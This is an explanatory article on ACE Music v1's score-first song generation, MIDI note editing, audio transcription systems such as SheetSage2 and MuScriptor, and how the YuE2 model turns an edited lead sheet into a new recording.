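# MIDI export and note editing in ACE Music v1

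## What is ACE Music v1, and what does it mean to edit a song's notes?

ACE Music v1 is an AI model that turns a written description into a finished recording with singing and instruments. It is made by a Chinese company known as ACE. Most song generators produce audio directly, but ACE Music v1 first writes a score of the song's notes and chords, then produces audio from it. ACE calls this method Symbolic CoT. It gives a user who dislikes a note a score to correct, rather than only the audio.

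### The company and its products

The company is called 时域科技 in Chinese and Timedomain in English. It has worked on artificial singing since its founding in 2018, according to the November 2026 DoNews column *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*. A user supplied a melody and lyrics, and its software produced a voice singing them.

量子位's *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet also called QbitAI, gives the fullest account of what came next. In 2019 the team released a phone app with virtual singers. It reached 200,000 daily users before unspecified "outside pressure" forced the team to withdraw it. Some of the users who stayed were professional musicians who wrote demos and reworked vocals with the app, and the team rebuilt it for them as a desktop program, ACE Studio. Suno, an American company, then showed that a single sentence was enough to generate a whole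 song. ACE began developing its own music generation model in March 2025. In *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*, founder and chief executive Guo Jing told the interviewer 祝 (2026) that an earlier model went live that December. ACE Music v1 drew wide notice in November 2026, when it took first place for songs with vocals in a blind listening ranking.

ACE Music v1 is the model, while ACE Music, without the "v1", is a website for the general public. Visitors can type a description, hum a tune, play a few notes on a keyboard or upload a picture or video for the model to set to music. A custom mode lets them write the lyrics, choose the style and specify the melody and chords. 量子位's reviewer usually received two songs in under a minute. The free plan allows up to ten songs a day, but downloads and commercial use require a subscription at $9.90 a month.

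ACE Studio is the professional desktop program. MuseHub's *ACE Studio*, a page in an online software store, lists it for macOS and Windows. It opens on a screen of separate tracks, much like other music software. 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026), a review by another Chinese technology outlet, presents a string piece that began as a file of notes. The user dragged the file into ACE Studio and assigned its tracks to AI instruments such as violin and cello, and the program played the notes in the file. Singing works the same way. The user enters a melody and words, listens, corrects any note that sounds wrong and hears the new version at once.

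Early in 2026, ACE Studio's product page still described the program as a tool for real musicians and "not a one-click generator". But in July Guo told 祝 that ACE Studio also has one-click generation, and that he would rather divide users into serious and casual than into professional and amateur. The difference that matters for editing is where the notes come from. In ACE Studio's original workflow, a person writes the notes and the software performs them, so the notes are there to edit from the start. ACE Music v1 composes the notes itself, so evidence that ACE Studio follows a corrected melody does not prove that ACE Music v1 does.

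Three more names turn up in the coverage:

- **ACE-Step 1.5** is an open model that ACE Studio develops jointly with StepFun, another Chinese AI company. In spring 2026 the project page of ACE-Step was sending people to the ACE Music website to try that model for free, so a review of "ACE Music" from those months may well concern ACE-Step. It too has a planning stage that its developers call chain of thought, but they describe the resulting plan as metadata, lyrics and captions, with no mention of a note-by-note score.
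- **ACEx** is the name 硅星人 gave in October 2026 to the music model that ACE trains on the editing choices of consenting ACE Studio users.
- **Miya** is a separate ACE product that makes joke songs, for example from someone's social media posts.

### Audio, MIDI and scores

An audio file stores a sound wave as a series of numbers, 44,100 per second for each channel at the usual CD rate. If a voice, a piano and a drum sound at once, the file stores the sum of their waves. It doesn't mark where a note begins or which instrument played it.

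MIDI is a data format that records which notes to play, when, for how long and how hard. It contains no sound, so a synthesizer or software instrument has to supply it. The same MIDI part can therefore sound like a guitar or a trumpet, as Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026) explains. MIDI dates from the 1980s, when musicians used it to connect hardware synthesizers and keep them in time. A MIDI file can hold up to 16 channels, enough to keep melody, chords, bass and drums separate.

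Suno concedes that even careful MIDI programming cannot express certain articulations and changes of timbre. The gap is large for singing. A MIDI note can specify an A for half a second, but not the breath before it or the colour of the vowel. According to *ACE Studio 2*, a product listing from the MIDI Association, ACE Studio adds its own controls for pronunciation, vibrato, breathing and vocal tension, among others. Anyone who edits a note and asks for a new recording leaves many such details to the software.

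A score is a description of a song's notes, chords, key, tempo and sections, on paper or in a computer-readable form. It overlaps with MIDI, but a songwriter's score will usually name the chords and mark where the chorus starts, while many MIDI files do neither. Key and time signatures are optional in MIDI. They don't affect playback, according to ChiptuneSAK's *The MIDI Music Format*, part of the documentation for a music conversion tool, but software needs them to turn the file into sheet music.

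Producers do most of this work in a DAW, or digital audio workstation, the software they use to record, arrange and mix. A DAW can hold MIDI and audio side by side. The audio often arrives as stems, tracks that each contain one part of the song, such as the vocals or the drums. With a vocal stem, a producer can mute the singer or add echo to the voice alone. But a stem is still audio, so it contains no list of notes.

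MIDI notes appear in a DAW on a piano roll, an editing screen that shows each note as a bar, with pitch on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. Ableton's *Editing MIDI Notes and Velocities*, a chapter of the manual for the DAW Live, explains that dragging a note up or down changes its pitch, dragging it sideways changes when it starts, and dragging one end changes its length. Each note also has a marker for its "velocity", or how hard it sounds. These are note-level edits, meaning that the user changes one note and the others stay the same. Live edits its own copy of the notes and leaves the imported MIDI file unchanged, so a producer who wants to use the corrected version elsewhere has to export it.

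### Why a producer wants the notes

Guo thinks musicians will want this kind of control for a commercial reason. Once everyone can get a well-made song at the press of a button, he told 祝, quality no longer makes a song stand out, and distinct ideas are scarce. A songwriter also has to keep listening and deciding, whereas the best washing machine needs no attention after the first press. Guo has a commercial interest in this view because he sells tools for that work. Musicians had practical reasons for wanting MIDI before his company existed, and those reasons don't depend on his theory.

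The simplest reason to edit a song's notes is to change the melody. A singer may find a note too high, or a songwriter may think of a better ending to a phrase, and with MIDI either change takes a few seconds. Another reason is to change the instrument. Suno gives the example of a synthesizer line from an old band session that its owner would like to hear played by a string quartet. The producer can keep every note and give the part to other instruments.

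Tempo is just as easy to change. As ChiptuneSAK explains, MIDI measures time in ticks, which are small fractions of a beat, and stores the tempo separately, so a producer can slow a song down without changing any notes.

A violinist at a recording session or a school choir needs printed parts, which notation software can make from MIDI if the notes line up with the beats. But a keyboard player may strike a note a hundredth of a second late. This sounds natural but can look absurd in print, because the software may write it as a tiny rest followed by a shortened note. Producers deal with this by quantizing, which means moving notes to the nearest point on a rhythmic grid. Ableton's program can also move them only part of the way, to keep some of the player's original timing.

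### One bar as an example

In this example, one bar of a song has four beats at 120 beats per minute, so each beat lasts half a second and the bar lasts two seconds. The singer sings C4, E4, G4 and E4, each for one beat. The letter gives the pitch and the digit gives the octave. MIDI numbers the pitches instead, counting up by one for every semitone (the step from one piano key to the next, black keys included), so these notes are 60, 64, 67 and 64. The numbers are more reliable than the names because some programs label note 60 as C3. Under the melody, a piano holds a C major chord (C, E and G).

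The singer would like the third note to be A4, number 69, and the chord to be A minor.

The two requests belong together. The original melody uses only notes from the C major chord. The new melody is C, E, A, E, and all of its notes are in the A minor chord (A, C and E). The A could be sung over the old chord, and plenty of songs do something similar, but it isn't part of that chord and is a whole tone away from the chord's G.

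A common setting for MIDI files divides each beat into 480 ticks. One tick is then about a thousandth of a second at this tempo. The third note starts after two beats, at tick 960, which is exactly one second in. The file has no entry that reads "G4, one beat long". As ChiptuneSAK explains, one message starts a note and another ends it, and the file stores only the number of ticks to wait between one message and the next. For the sung line, that comes to eight messages:

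| Tick | Time | Wait stored in the file | Original message | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 s | 0 | start note 60 (C4) | same |
| 480 | 0.5 s | 480 | end note 60 | same |
| 480 | 0.5 s | 0 | start note 64 (E4) | same |
| 960 | 1.0 s | 480 | end note 64 | same |
| 960 | 1.0 s | 0 | start note 67 (G4) | **start note 69 (A4)** |
| 1440 | 1.5 s | 480 | end note 67 | **end note 69** |
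| 1440 | 1.5 s | 0 | start note 64 (E4) | same |
| 1920 | 2.0 s | 480 | end note 64 | same |

Each start message also carries a velocity from 1 to 127, but the edit changes only the pitch number, which appears in both the start and end messages. On a piano roll, the producer drags the third note's bar up two rows and the program rewrites both messages. If the producer later lowers the tempo to 60 beats per minute, the note will stay at tick 960 but start two seconds in.

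Changing the chord is slightly harder, because an ordinary MIDI file has no standard message for "C major", only the notes that sound together. Suppose the piano plays C3, E3 and G3 (48, 52 and 55) for the whole bar. C major and A minor share two of their three notes, so raising the G by two semitones, from 55 to 57, turns the piano's chord into A minor (C, E and A). A real arrangement may also have a bass guitar on a low C, a second guitar and backing singers. The bass would normally move down to A, and every part that still has a G needs checking. In a score with chord symbols, the same change is a single correction from "C" to "Am", but the person or program performing it then has to work out what each instrument should play.

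The melody edit changes the frequency of the sung note. In standard tuning, note number *n* has a frequency of 440 × 2^((*n* − 69)/12) hertz, or vibrations per second, so note 67 is about 392 hertz and note 69 is 440. The singer's frequency therefore has to rise by roughly 12 percent for half a second, on the same syllable, with no audible break between the edited note and the E on either side.

Most song generators output only audio, as 量子位 points out, so their users have no list of notes in which to change a MIDI pitch from 67 to 69. Even this small change is hard, because they have to alter half a second of singing and two seconds of accompaniment inside a finished recording.

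## How can notes be changed in a song that exists only as audio?

In the example bar, the singer's third note is a G at 392 hertz, and the producer wants an A at 440. Software can't simply move up all the sound at 392 hertz, because some of it comes from the piano. A piano string, like a voice, also vibrates at multiples of its main frequency. The piano's G3 is at 196 hertz, so it also produces sound at twice that, 392. Its C3 is at 130.8 hertz, and three times that is also about 392. The recording therefore contains sound from three notes at the same frequency, and only one of them should move. The G's echo also continues under the E that follows, and a clean edit has to change that echo too.

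A generator that goes straight from prompt to audio has no list of notes inside it either. *YuE2* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly documented song model that can work with or without a score. ACE Studio contributed to YuE2, but YuE2 is a different model from ACE Music v1. Without a score, YuE2 turns the prompt and lyrics into 25 codes per second, each from a list of 32,768, and then turns the codes into sound. Each code describes the whole mix. The singer's G would span 12 or 13 codes that also describe the piano, so a user could not change the G to an A by editing a single code.

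### Regenerating the passage

The simplest way to change a note is to regenerate the passage that contains it, though the new take may not have the note the user wants. The software keeps the audio on either side, and the model fills the gap with something that fits. The user doesn't need to know any note names, and the result is finished audio. This may be enough for a request as vague as "a livelier ending".

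Whether a new take has a specific note is a matter of luck. Suppose that one take in ten has an A on the third beat. The user then needs ten takes on average, and about one time in eight, none of the first twenty will have it. If the other three notes must also stay the same, and each has an even chance of doing so, only one take in 80 has all four notes right. These odds are invented, but the real odds also get worse with every note that the user wants to keep.

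Chinese users call repeatedly regenerating a song 抽卡 ("drawing cards"), after the random draws in mobile games. *全球首个「改歌」AI来了！清华北大团队出手，终结疯狂抽卡* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes a user who regenerates a song to fix one word. This fixes the word, but the introduction changes and the singer sounds like someone else. After twenty more draws, the song is further from the first version than ever. Regenerating only the passage with the wrong word would preserve the introduction, but the notes within that passage could still change.

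A test of YuE2 suggests how much those notes can vary. Yuan and colleagues had the model write two scores for the same prompt and lyrics, then compared each score with the recording made from the other. On a scale where 1 means the same notes in the same order, the melodies averaged 0.22, so the prompt and lyrics alone do little to determine the melody. A model that fills a gap can also use the surrounding music, so its notes may vary less.

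### Separating the song into stems

Another approach is to split the song into separate parts, called stems, before editing the notes. Stem separation software estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency belongs to the voice, the drums, the bass and so on. At 392 hertz in the example, it must divide the sound between singer and piano. Assigning too much to the singer leaves a trace of piano in the vocal stem, while assigning too little makes the voice sound thin.

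A clean vocal stem may be enough for the melody edit, since pitch-correction software can raise one sung note by a whole tone. The chord is harder to edit because the piano's notes still overlap within its stem. A producer who wants a new rhythm or a different instrument needs transcription, which recovers notes and chords from a finished recording. The producer transcribes each stem into MIDI, edits the notes, and has a software instrument or a singing program perform the part again. This new performance follows the edited notes and replaces the original one.

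Some transcriptions are too rough for this. Acousterr, a transcription tool, gives each stem its own track of notes that the user can drag. But all the notes have the same fixed length, because the tool uses only the point where each one starts. That is enough for learning a riff, but someone would have to restore the length of every held note before a singing program could use the transcription.

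### How SheetSage2 transcribes a song

SheetSage2 is the transcriber that Yuan and colleagues built alongside YuE2. It works on the full mix, so it doesn't need stems, and it produces a lead sheet, which is a score that gives the melody and chord symbols but not every instrument's part.

The first stage is an audio encoder, a neural network that turns the recording into 25 sets of numbers per second. Its developers pretrained it on about 700,000 hours of audio by hiding stretches of a recording and training it to predict codes that describe the hidden stretches. The encoder processes up to five minutes at a time, and the numbers for each moment also depend on the music before and after it. A faint note in one chorus can therefore be easier to identify if the same tune is clear in another.

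A second network, the decoder, then writes a list of musical events in order of time. Each beat begins with a time stamp, rounded to a hundredth of a second, and a position in the bar. Chords, notes and section names follow. If the example bar began eight seconds into a song and opened a verse, a correct list would contain this:

| Time stamp | Position | Events on that beat |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 s | beat 1 of 4 | verse begins; C major chord; sung note 60, one beat long |
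| 8.50 s | beat 2 of 4 | sung note 64, one beat long |
| 9.00 s | beat 3 of 4 | sung note 67, one beat long |
| 9.50 s | beat 4 of 4 | sung note 64, one beat long |

The decoder adds one event at a time. With *h* for the encoder's output and *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the events, the probability of a whole list is

p(*e* | *h*) = ∏ p(*e*ₙ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ₋₁, *h*).

The probability of each event depends on the recording and all the events already in the list. At each step, the program picks the most probable event its grammar allows. It positions notes between beats relative to the last time stamp, in quarter-beat steps, so a misplaced beat can shift the notes after it.

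In the last stage, an ordinary program rather than a neural network converts the events into ABC notation, a plain-text format for scores. The program adds bar lines, rests and ties, and keeps sung and instrumental melodies separate. With a quarter note as the basic length, the example bar becomes `"C" C E G E |`, with the chord symbol in quotation marks. The producer's edit would change it to `"Am" C E A E |`.

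### How accurate the transcriptions are

Yuan and colleagues compared SheetSage2 with other systems on 15 combinations of benchmark and measure, and it came first on 12. Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of transcribed notes that are correct with the share of real notes that the software found. A perfect transcription scores 100. The chord scores are the share of playing time labeled with the correct major or minor chord.

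| Task | Recordings | SheetSage2 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sung melody | 100 pop songs (RWC-Pop) | 82.51 | 62.71 |
| Sung melody | 200 rock songs (Rock Corpus) | 67.08 | 49.19 |
| Sung and instrumental melody | RWC-Pop | 75.29 | 64.02 |
| Chords | 142 tracks (osu2017) | 90.08 | 86.55 |
| Chords | 1,217 tracks (Chords1217) | 83.81 | **83.94** |
| Chords | 113 jazz recordings (JAAH) | 64.50 | 59.45 |
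| Beats | 999 tracks (GTZAN) | 86.27 | **89.01** |
| Section boundaries, within half a second | 200 songs (HarmonixSet) | 67.96 | **70.63** |

Bold marks the three scores that SheetSage2 failed to beat. It transcribes melody much better than its predecessor, SheetSage1, but still makes plenty of mistakes. If a song has 300 sung notes and the transcriber writes down 300, a score of 82.5 means about 248 are right. The other 52 are wrong, and 52 real notes have no match. At the Rock Corpus score, about a hundred would be wrong.

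The melody scores are also based on a loose standard. A note counts as correct if it starts within 50 milliseconds of the real one and has the right letter name, even if it is in the wrong octave. When the note ends doesn't affect the score.

A lead sheet leaves out most of the arrangement. MuScriptor, a July 2026 model from the research lab Kyutai, the company Mirelo AI and the Paris music research institute IRCAM, transcribes the whole band. Rouard, Krause and colleagues (*MuScriptor*, 2026) trained it first on audio synthesized from 1.45 million MIDI files, then on 170,000 real recordings with matching notes, and finally with reinforcement learning on 300 pieces whose notes they had checked by hand. Its F1 score for pitches and start times was 26.1 with synthesized audio alone, 52.5 after training on real recordings, and 60.4 after the last stage.

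The test used 372 tracks, mostly with several instruments. The score fell to 49.0 when the end of each note also had to be right, and was 48.2 on a measure that also required the correct instrument and included drums. An earlier system, YourMT3+, scored 32.5, 17.8 and 21.9 on the same three measures. The researchers helped MuScriptor by giving it the list of instruments in each track.

MuScriptor had more trouble with pop songs from the RWC collection, where SheetSage2 got its best melody score. It scored 46.1 for pitches and start times, and 25.6 on the strictest measure. MuScriptor has to find every instrument's notes and put them in the right octave, so these scores don't make it the worse transcriber. But a producer who wants the complete arrangement of a pop song as MIDI should expect to repair a lot of it. Mirelo and Kyutai's *MuScriptor* page also limits the model to non-commercial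 use.

### The errors a musician notices

**Wrong octaves** are a natural mistake because every frequency in a G4 (a multiple of 392 hertz) can also occur in a G3 (a multiple of 196 hertz). If a whole part is an octave too low, the producer can quickly select it and move it up. One wrong note in the middle of a phrase is worse because it makes the singer leap an octave and back. SheetSage2's melody scores don't penalize either error.

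**Missed notes** take more work to fix than wrong ones because the producer has no bar to drag and must work out the note by ear. In a vocal part, a missing note also leaves a syllable with no note to be sung on. MuScriptor's notation can hold only one note of a given pitch at a time in each instrument group, so it misses notes when, for example, two guitars double a line. Rouard and colleagues removed the shorter of such notes from their main test. When they put them back, the score for pitches and start times fell from 60.4 to 51.8.

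**Shifted onsets** can spoil a groove even when they fall within a test's tolerance. At 120 beats per minute, the 50-millisecond tolerance is 48 of the 480 ticks in a beat, and a snare drum that late sounds sloppy. On a set of choir recordings, MuScriptor scored 80.7 for which pitches sound at each moment but only 14.4 for pitches and start times. Rouard and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of marking exactly when a choral note begins, so the reference notes may be at fault too. SheetSage2 also quantizes every note to a quarter-beat grid, which removes a singer's deliberate delay and doesn't fit triplets, which divide a beat into three.

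**Lost expression** would remain a problem even if every note were correct. Both systems' event lists record each note's pitch, timing, and instrument or melody track, but not loudness, vibrato or slides. A singer's slide from E up to G may be transcribed as two plain notes, or with a stray F between them.

### Models that edit an existing song

The most direct solution to the producer's problem is a model that changes selected notes and leaves the rest of the recording alone. On 30 November 2026, 新智元 reported on such a system, MuLa Studio, by a team with roots at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and called it the first of its kind in the world. It accepts any finished song of up to six minutes, whether made by a person or an AI, and recovers the notes, chords and lyrics. The user drags notes on a piano roll, or describes a change in words and approves the notes that the software proposes.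 The model then generates new vocals from the edited notes for the selected passage only, and the software puts them back into the original recording. The demonstration changes the vocal melody between 0:16 and 0:32 of a song more than three minutes long.

MuLa Studio does change notes, and the team's promise to leave everything outside the selection untouched is credible because software can copy that audio. Editing inside the selection is harder, because the new singing has to match the old voice and join it smoothly at both ends. The user is also editing a transcription, so if it has a wrong note elsewhere in the passage, the model may sing that one too.

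The published test results are for a sister project, MuLaCover, whose paper was accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS for 2026. MuLaCover makes covers by taking a lead sheet of the original song and performing it in a new style. In a blind test, 22 listeners gave it 3.75 out of 5 for musicality, compared with 3.31 for ACE-Step 1.5. These results don't measure whether an edited note comes out at the right pitch. Both projects build on the team's open HeartMuLa models. In the tests in *HeartMuLa* (2026), the models' main advantage was clear lyrics, which should help with a re-sung line.

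Other cover models also replace the whole performance. *SongEcho* presents one that keeps the original vocal melody but generates new vocals and accompaniment. YuE2 can also make covers from automatic transcriptions. Yuan and colleagues transcribed 948 songs with SheetSage2 and had YuE2 perform them in other styles. For 71 percent of the covers, software that matches different versions of a song ranked another recording of the same work first. Without the transcriptions, the figure was 0.3 percent. The transcriptions clearly kept the tunes recognizable, but some notes may still be wrong, since people can recognize a song with several wrong notes and the software may be able to as well.

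### MIDI from the score and MIDI from the recording

A generator that writes a score before it makes audio can supply MIDI without transcription. A program converts the score directly, so the MIDI contains the notes the model worked from, in the right octave and bar. For example, a G4 on the third beat becomes note 67 at tick 960.

The recording may still differ from the written notes. Yuan and colleagues print two scores, one from YuE2's own plan and one from a SheetSage2 transcription, and music experts corrected both against the finished recordings. A band that wants to play a song exactly as recorded should check either kind of file by ear.

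The difference is greater for editing. If the producer changes one note in the original score and regenerates the song, the other notes in the score stay the same. If the producer starts from a transcription, its mistakes go into the new version along with the edit. In the 300-note song, that could mean about fifty accidental changes.

A MIDI file transcribed from audio can look identical in a DAW to one that contains the notes of the original score. Regular timing doesn't prove that the notes came from the score, because SheetSage2 also puts its transcribed notes on a grid.

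## How does a score become a finished song?

ACE writes a score before it generates the audio, a method called Symbolic CoT. The name comes from "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to 量子位, the score represents notes, beats and chords as symbols, so a language model can write or revise one too.

ACE's team demonstrated this with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They asked it for a medley of Chinese hits from around 2000. Claude researched eight songs online, picked out their best-known choruses, gave them a common tempo and key, and wrote an 88-bar score with transitions between them. It then called ACE Music, which produced a five-minute recording. DoNews reports that agents built on GPT can do the same. So ACE Music accepts a score it didn't write, and note editing depends on this. Neither article measures how many of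 Claude's notes ended up in the recording.

Little else about the model's internals is public. The two articles don't name the notation, list the instruments in the score or explain how notes turn into sound. ACE does publish research, and Guo Jing co-wrote the paper on ACE-Step 1.5, but no comparable paper on ACE Music v1 has come to light. ACE-Step 1.5 is a poor guide to the newer model because it plans only general features of a song, such as tempo, key and structure.

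### YuE2, the closest documented design

YuE2, released in September 2026, is a better guide because it also writes notes and chords before it makes audio. *YuE2* lists addresses for its lead contributor, Ruibin Yuan, at both ACE Studio and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. 量子位 reports that Yuan is ACE's chief scientist and led the original YuE project.

Neither these links nor any other public evidence shows that the two models share an architecture. Blind listening tests hint at a difference. ACE Music v1 narrowly beat Suno v6 in the November ranking, while the music experts recruited by Yuan and colleagues preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59.3 percent to 31.6 percent, even with YuE2's best song chosen from eight attempts. This comparison is rough because the tests had different listeners and prompts.

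### From prompt to sound

YuE2 has three stages. It writes a score, expands the score into "semantic tokens" that describe the music 25 times a second, and uses both to produce "acoustic latents", which are compressed sound. A decoder then turns the latents into stereo audio. Yuan and colleagues summarize the process in one equation:

p(*s*, *c*, *z* | *y*) = p(*s*, *c* | *y*) × p(*z* | *y*, *s*, *c*)

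Here *y* is the user's request (the style description and lyrics), *s* is the score, *c* is the semantic tokens, and *z* is the acoustic latents. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a complete song, with its score, tokens and latents, given the request. The right side splits this into two steps, in which the model generates the score and tokens from the request, then the latents from the request, score and tokens.

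Because the score comes before the tokens, the first factor splits again:

p(*s*, *c* | *y*) = p(*s* | *y*) × p(*c* | *y*, *s*)

This second split makes editing possible, because a user can replace *s* with another score and the model can still generate *c* and *z* from it.

The example bar lasts two seconds, and each stage describes it in more detail than the one before:

| Stage | What it contains | Size for the example bar |
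|---|---|---|
| Score | Plain text | `"C" C E G E \|` |
| Semantic tokens | Codes from a list of 32,768 | 50 codes |
| Acoustic latents | Sets of 64 numbers | 50 sets, or 3,200 numbers |
| Stereo audio at 48 kHz | Samples of two sound waves | 192,000 numbers |

**The score** is in ABC notation. With its header, a short file for the example bar might look like this:

```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/4
Q:1/4=120
K:C
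"C" C E G E |
```

The first line numbers the tune. The next four set the meter, the basic note length (a quarter note), the tempo and the key. The last line is the bar itself. Capital letters are notes in the octave from middle C upward, and lowercase letters would be notes in the octave above. A number after a letter makes the note longer, so `G2` would last two beats here. YuE2's scores also label sections such as the verse and chorus, and have separate lines for the sung melody and the main instrumental melody.

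YuE2 writes ABC with the same vocabulary of text fragments it uses for prompts and lyrics, and no grammar checker prevents mistakes. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues generated 384 scores, four of which broke off early and were invalid.

**The semantic tokens** are the same codes that YuE2 uses when it works without a score. Each token covers 40 milliseconds and is one of 32,768 codes, which takes 15 bits to specify, so the stream is 375 bits per second. Uncompressed 16-bit stereo at 48 kHz is about 1.5 million bits per second, roughly 4,000 times as much.

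Training determined which information about each moment of a recording was most useful for its code to carry. The tokenizer, a network that converts recordings into codes, had to support predictions of the lyrics, the balance of frequencies and the letter names of the notes that were sounding. Yuan and colleagues tested what the conversion preserved by training small networks to recognize musical features from the tokenizer's internal numbers just before and just after it. The conversion preserved beats well, with the score for finding them falling only from 89.8 to 86.4, but it lost some information about genre, where accuracy fell from 84.1 percent to 65.9 percent.

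**The acoustic latents** supply much of the missing detail. There are also 25 per second, but each is a set of 64 numbers that can take any value, rather than a choice from a list. The decoder turns each set into 1,920 samples for the left channel and 1,920 for the right. One such decoder comes with an encoder that converts audio into latents, according to its documentation, *YuE2-Vae-legacy*, from Multimodal Art Projection (M-A-P), the group that publishes YuE2.

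### Left to right, then all at once

YuE2 writes the score and the semantic tokens from left to right, one item at a time, as SheetSage2 does with its list of events. Each new item depends on the request and everything already written. This works well when each item is chosen from a list, because the model can choose one note and then the next to fit it.

The latents for the entire song start as random noise. The model then adjusts all of them together, over many small steps, until they describe music. At each step, every latent can depend on those before and after it. This is useful because a singer's breath has to lead into the next phrase, and an echo has to match the note before it.

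The method is called flow matching. In training, the model receives a mixture of real latents and noise:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *z*₀ + *t* *ε*

The real latent is *z*₀, the noise is *ε*, and *t* runs from 0 (all music) to 1 (all noise). The model learns to estimate *ε* − *z*₀, the direction from the music toward the noise. To generate a song, it starts at *t* = 1 and moves the opposite way.

Suppose one of the 64 numbers should be 0.8 and its random starting value is −0.4. The correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2, and subtracting it from the starting value gives −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8. With a perfect estimate of the direction, one step would be enough. But the model's first estimate is rough because the noise is compatible with many different recordings, so the model takes a small step and estimates again. Yuan and colleagues used 32 steps to generate covers.

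A single network with 3.58 billion parameters handles both the left-to-right stages and the latents. It uses separate weights for each but a shared attention calculation, which lets one position depend on others. Scores and tokens can depend only on earlier text, notes and tokens, while latents can depend on everything.

The score is complete before the model generates the first semantic token, so even the tokens for the introduction can depend on the final chorus. An edit near the end of a song can therefore affect how the beginning sounds.

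### Scores for recordings that had none

YuE2 needed recordings with matching scores to learn how a score becomes sound, but the recordings in its training set came without scores. The set contains about 346,000 hours of music, or 39 years. According to Yuan and colleagues, it is mainly synthetic data and music released under CC0, a declaration that gives up copyright.

SheetSage2 automatically transcribed each recording into an ABC score, the tokenizer turned it into semantic tokens, and an encoder turned it into latents. Other AI models described the style and transcribed the lyrics. Together, these steps made each recording a complete example of how a request becomes a score and then sound.

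SheetSage2 needed training data too. Musicians have annotated some recordings by hand, but one collection may have chords and another only beats or melodies. A simpler transcriber, SheetSage2-Prober, was therefore trained first, on a mixture of these collections and on audio synthesized from MIDI files, whose notes were already known. The Prober then labeled 441,094 recordings, about 28,000 hours of music, and SheetSage2 learned only from those labels. YuE2's training scores therefore come from a model that learned from another model's labels, not directly from human annotations.

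This matters for editing because wherever SheetSage2 wrote a wrong note, YuE2 had an example of a recording that didn't follow its score. Many such examples could make a model follow the notes it receives less closely, although Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

Some of the simplification is harmless or even useful. When SheetSage2 transcribed a singer's slide as two plain notes, the result was a training example of plain notes sung with a slide. YuE2 can learn from such examples to add expression that the score doesn't mark.

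YuE2's training also included tasks with parts of the chain missing. It mixed four tasks in equal proportion: one with both the score and the semantic tokens, one without the score, one without the tokens, and one with neither. This is why the same model can generate a song with or without a score. In the task without tokens, the score was the only source of notes for producing the latents, so an A written in the score can influence the sound directly as well as through the tokens.

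### The edited bar, stage by stage

In ABC, the producer's edit changes `"C" C E G E |` to `"Am" C E A E |`. The key can stay the same, since A minor is an ordinary chord in C major.

M-A-P's *YuE2-3B*, the model's documentation page, explains how to make such an edit. YuE2 can save the score along with the finished song. The user edits a copy of the score and runs the model again with it, normally with the same lyrics. The user can also request only the score and correct it before generating any audio.

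To make the new song, YuE2 keeps the edited score fixed and continues from it as if it had generated that score itself. It draws new tokens and latents from p(*c*, *z* | *y*, *s̃*), where *s̃* is the edited score. The old tokens and latents don't appear in this expression because YuE2 discards them.

If the bar starts exactly eight seconds into the song, the new A lasts from 9.0 to 9.5 seconds. Twelve tokens fall entirely within the A, and the next token covers the last 20 milliseconds of the A and the first 20 of the following E. The chord lasts for the whole bar, so its change from C major to A minor affects all 50 tokens. The new latents also have to fit the new notes, and the decoder turns those latents into sound.

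The old tokens for this bar would be useless because they describe a G over a C major chord. If YuE2 kept them and changed only the score, the latents would depend on contradictory descriptions of the same moment.

Outside the edited bar, the written notes stay the same, but YuE2 still generates every token and latent again, so the result is a new performance of the corrected score. The singer may take a breath in another place or sound slightly different, and the drummer's fill before the chorus may change. In the editing tests by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the unedited melody and harmony survived, but details of the first take that were never in the score can still be lost.

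M-A-P's example reuses the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Doing so may keep the new version closer to the old one, but it can't guarantee the same performance. Editing the score changes the token probabilities, and once one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different preceding sequence.

A producer who wants to keep the rest of the first recording could try to cut the new bar out of the second and paste it into the first. The score gives a tempo but no time stamps, so the bar may not start at exactly 8.00 seconds in both recordings. The voice, the room sound and the balance of the instruments would also have to match at the joins.

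M-A-P measured an average of 71 seconds to generate songs about three and a half minutes long on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A producer can therefore regenerate the whole song several times in a few minutes to try different versions of an edit, though each version is another full performance to listen through.

### What a lead sheet leaves out

YuE2's score is a lead sheet, so it doesn't give the drum pattern, the bass line, the guitar strumming or the notes of the piano accompaniment. It also doesn't specify how the singer should pronounce a vowel, bend a pitch or get louder toward the end of a phrase.

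Some songs don't fit the format even at this level of detail. SheetSage2 recognizes only five meters (2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 3/8 and 6/8), so it can't correctly label a song in 5/4 or 7/8. Each score in the tests by Yuan and colleagues also had a single tempo, so it couldn't show a gradual slowing at the end.

One practical advantage of the lead sheet is that it is short. YuE2 can handle 24,576 items at once, and a six-minute song needs 9,000 semantic tokens and 9,000 latents. That leaves about 6,600 items for the style description, lyrics and score. A full arrangement with every drum hit would use far more of those than a lead sheet does.

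Any MIDI file that a program makes from the lead sheet has the same limits. The melody of the edited bar converts directly into notes 60, 64, 69 and 64. The converter has to choose the notes for "Am", and might hold A3, C4 and E4 for four beats. The piano in the original example used C3, E3 and A3, and the pianist in the recording may play the notes one after another. All of these are A minor, so the MIDI file can match the chord symbol and still differ from the recorded part.

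The file would have no drums, because the score has none. The converter would also have to assign each note an arbitrary velocity, probably the same one throughout. The file would be useful for changing the tune, printing a chart or starting a new arrangement. Someone who wants the exact bass line or drum groove has to transcribe it from the recording.

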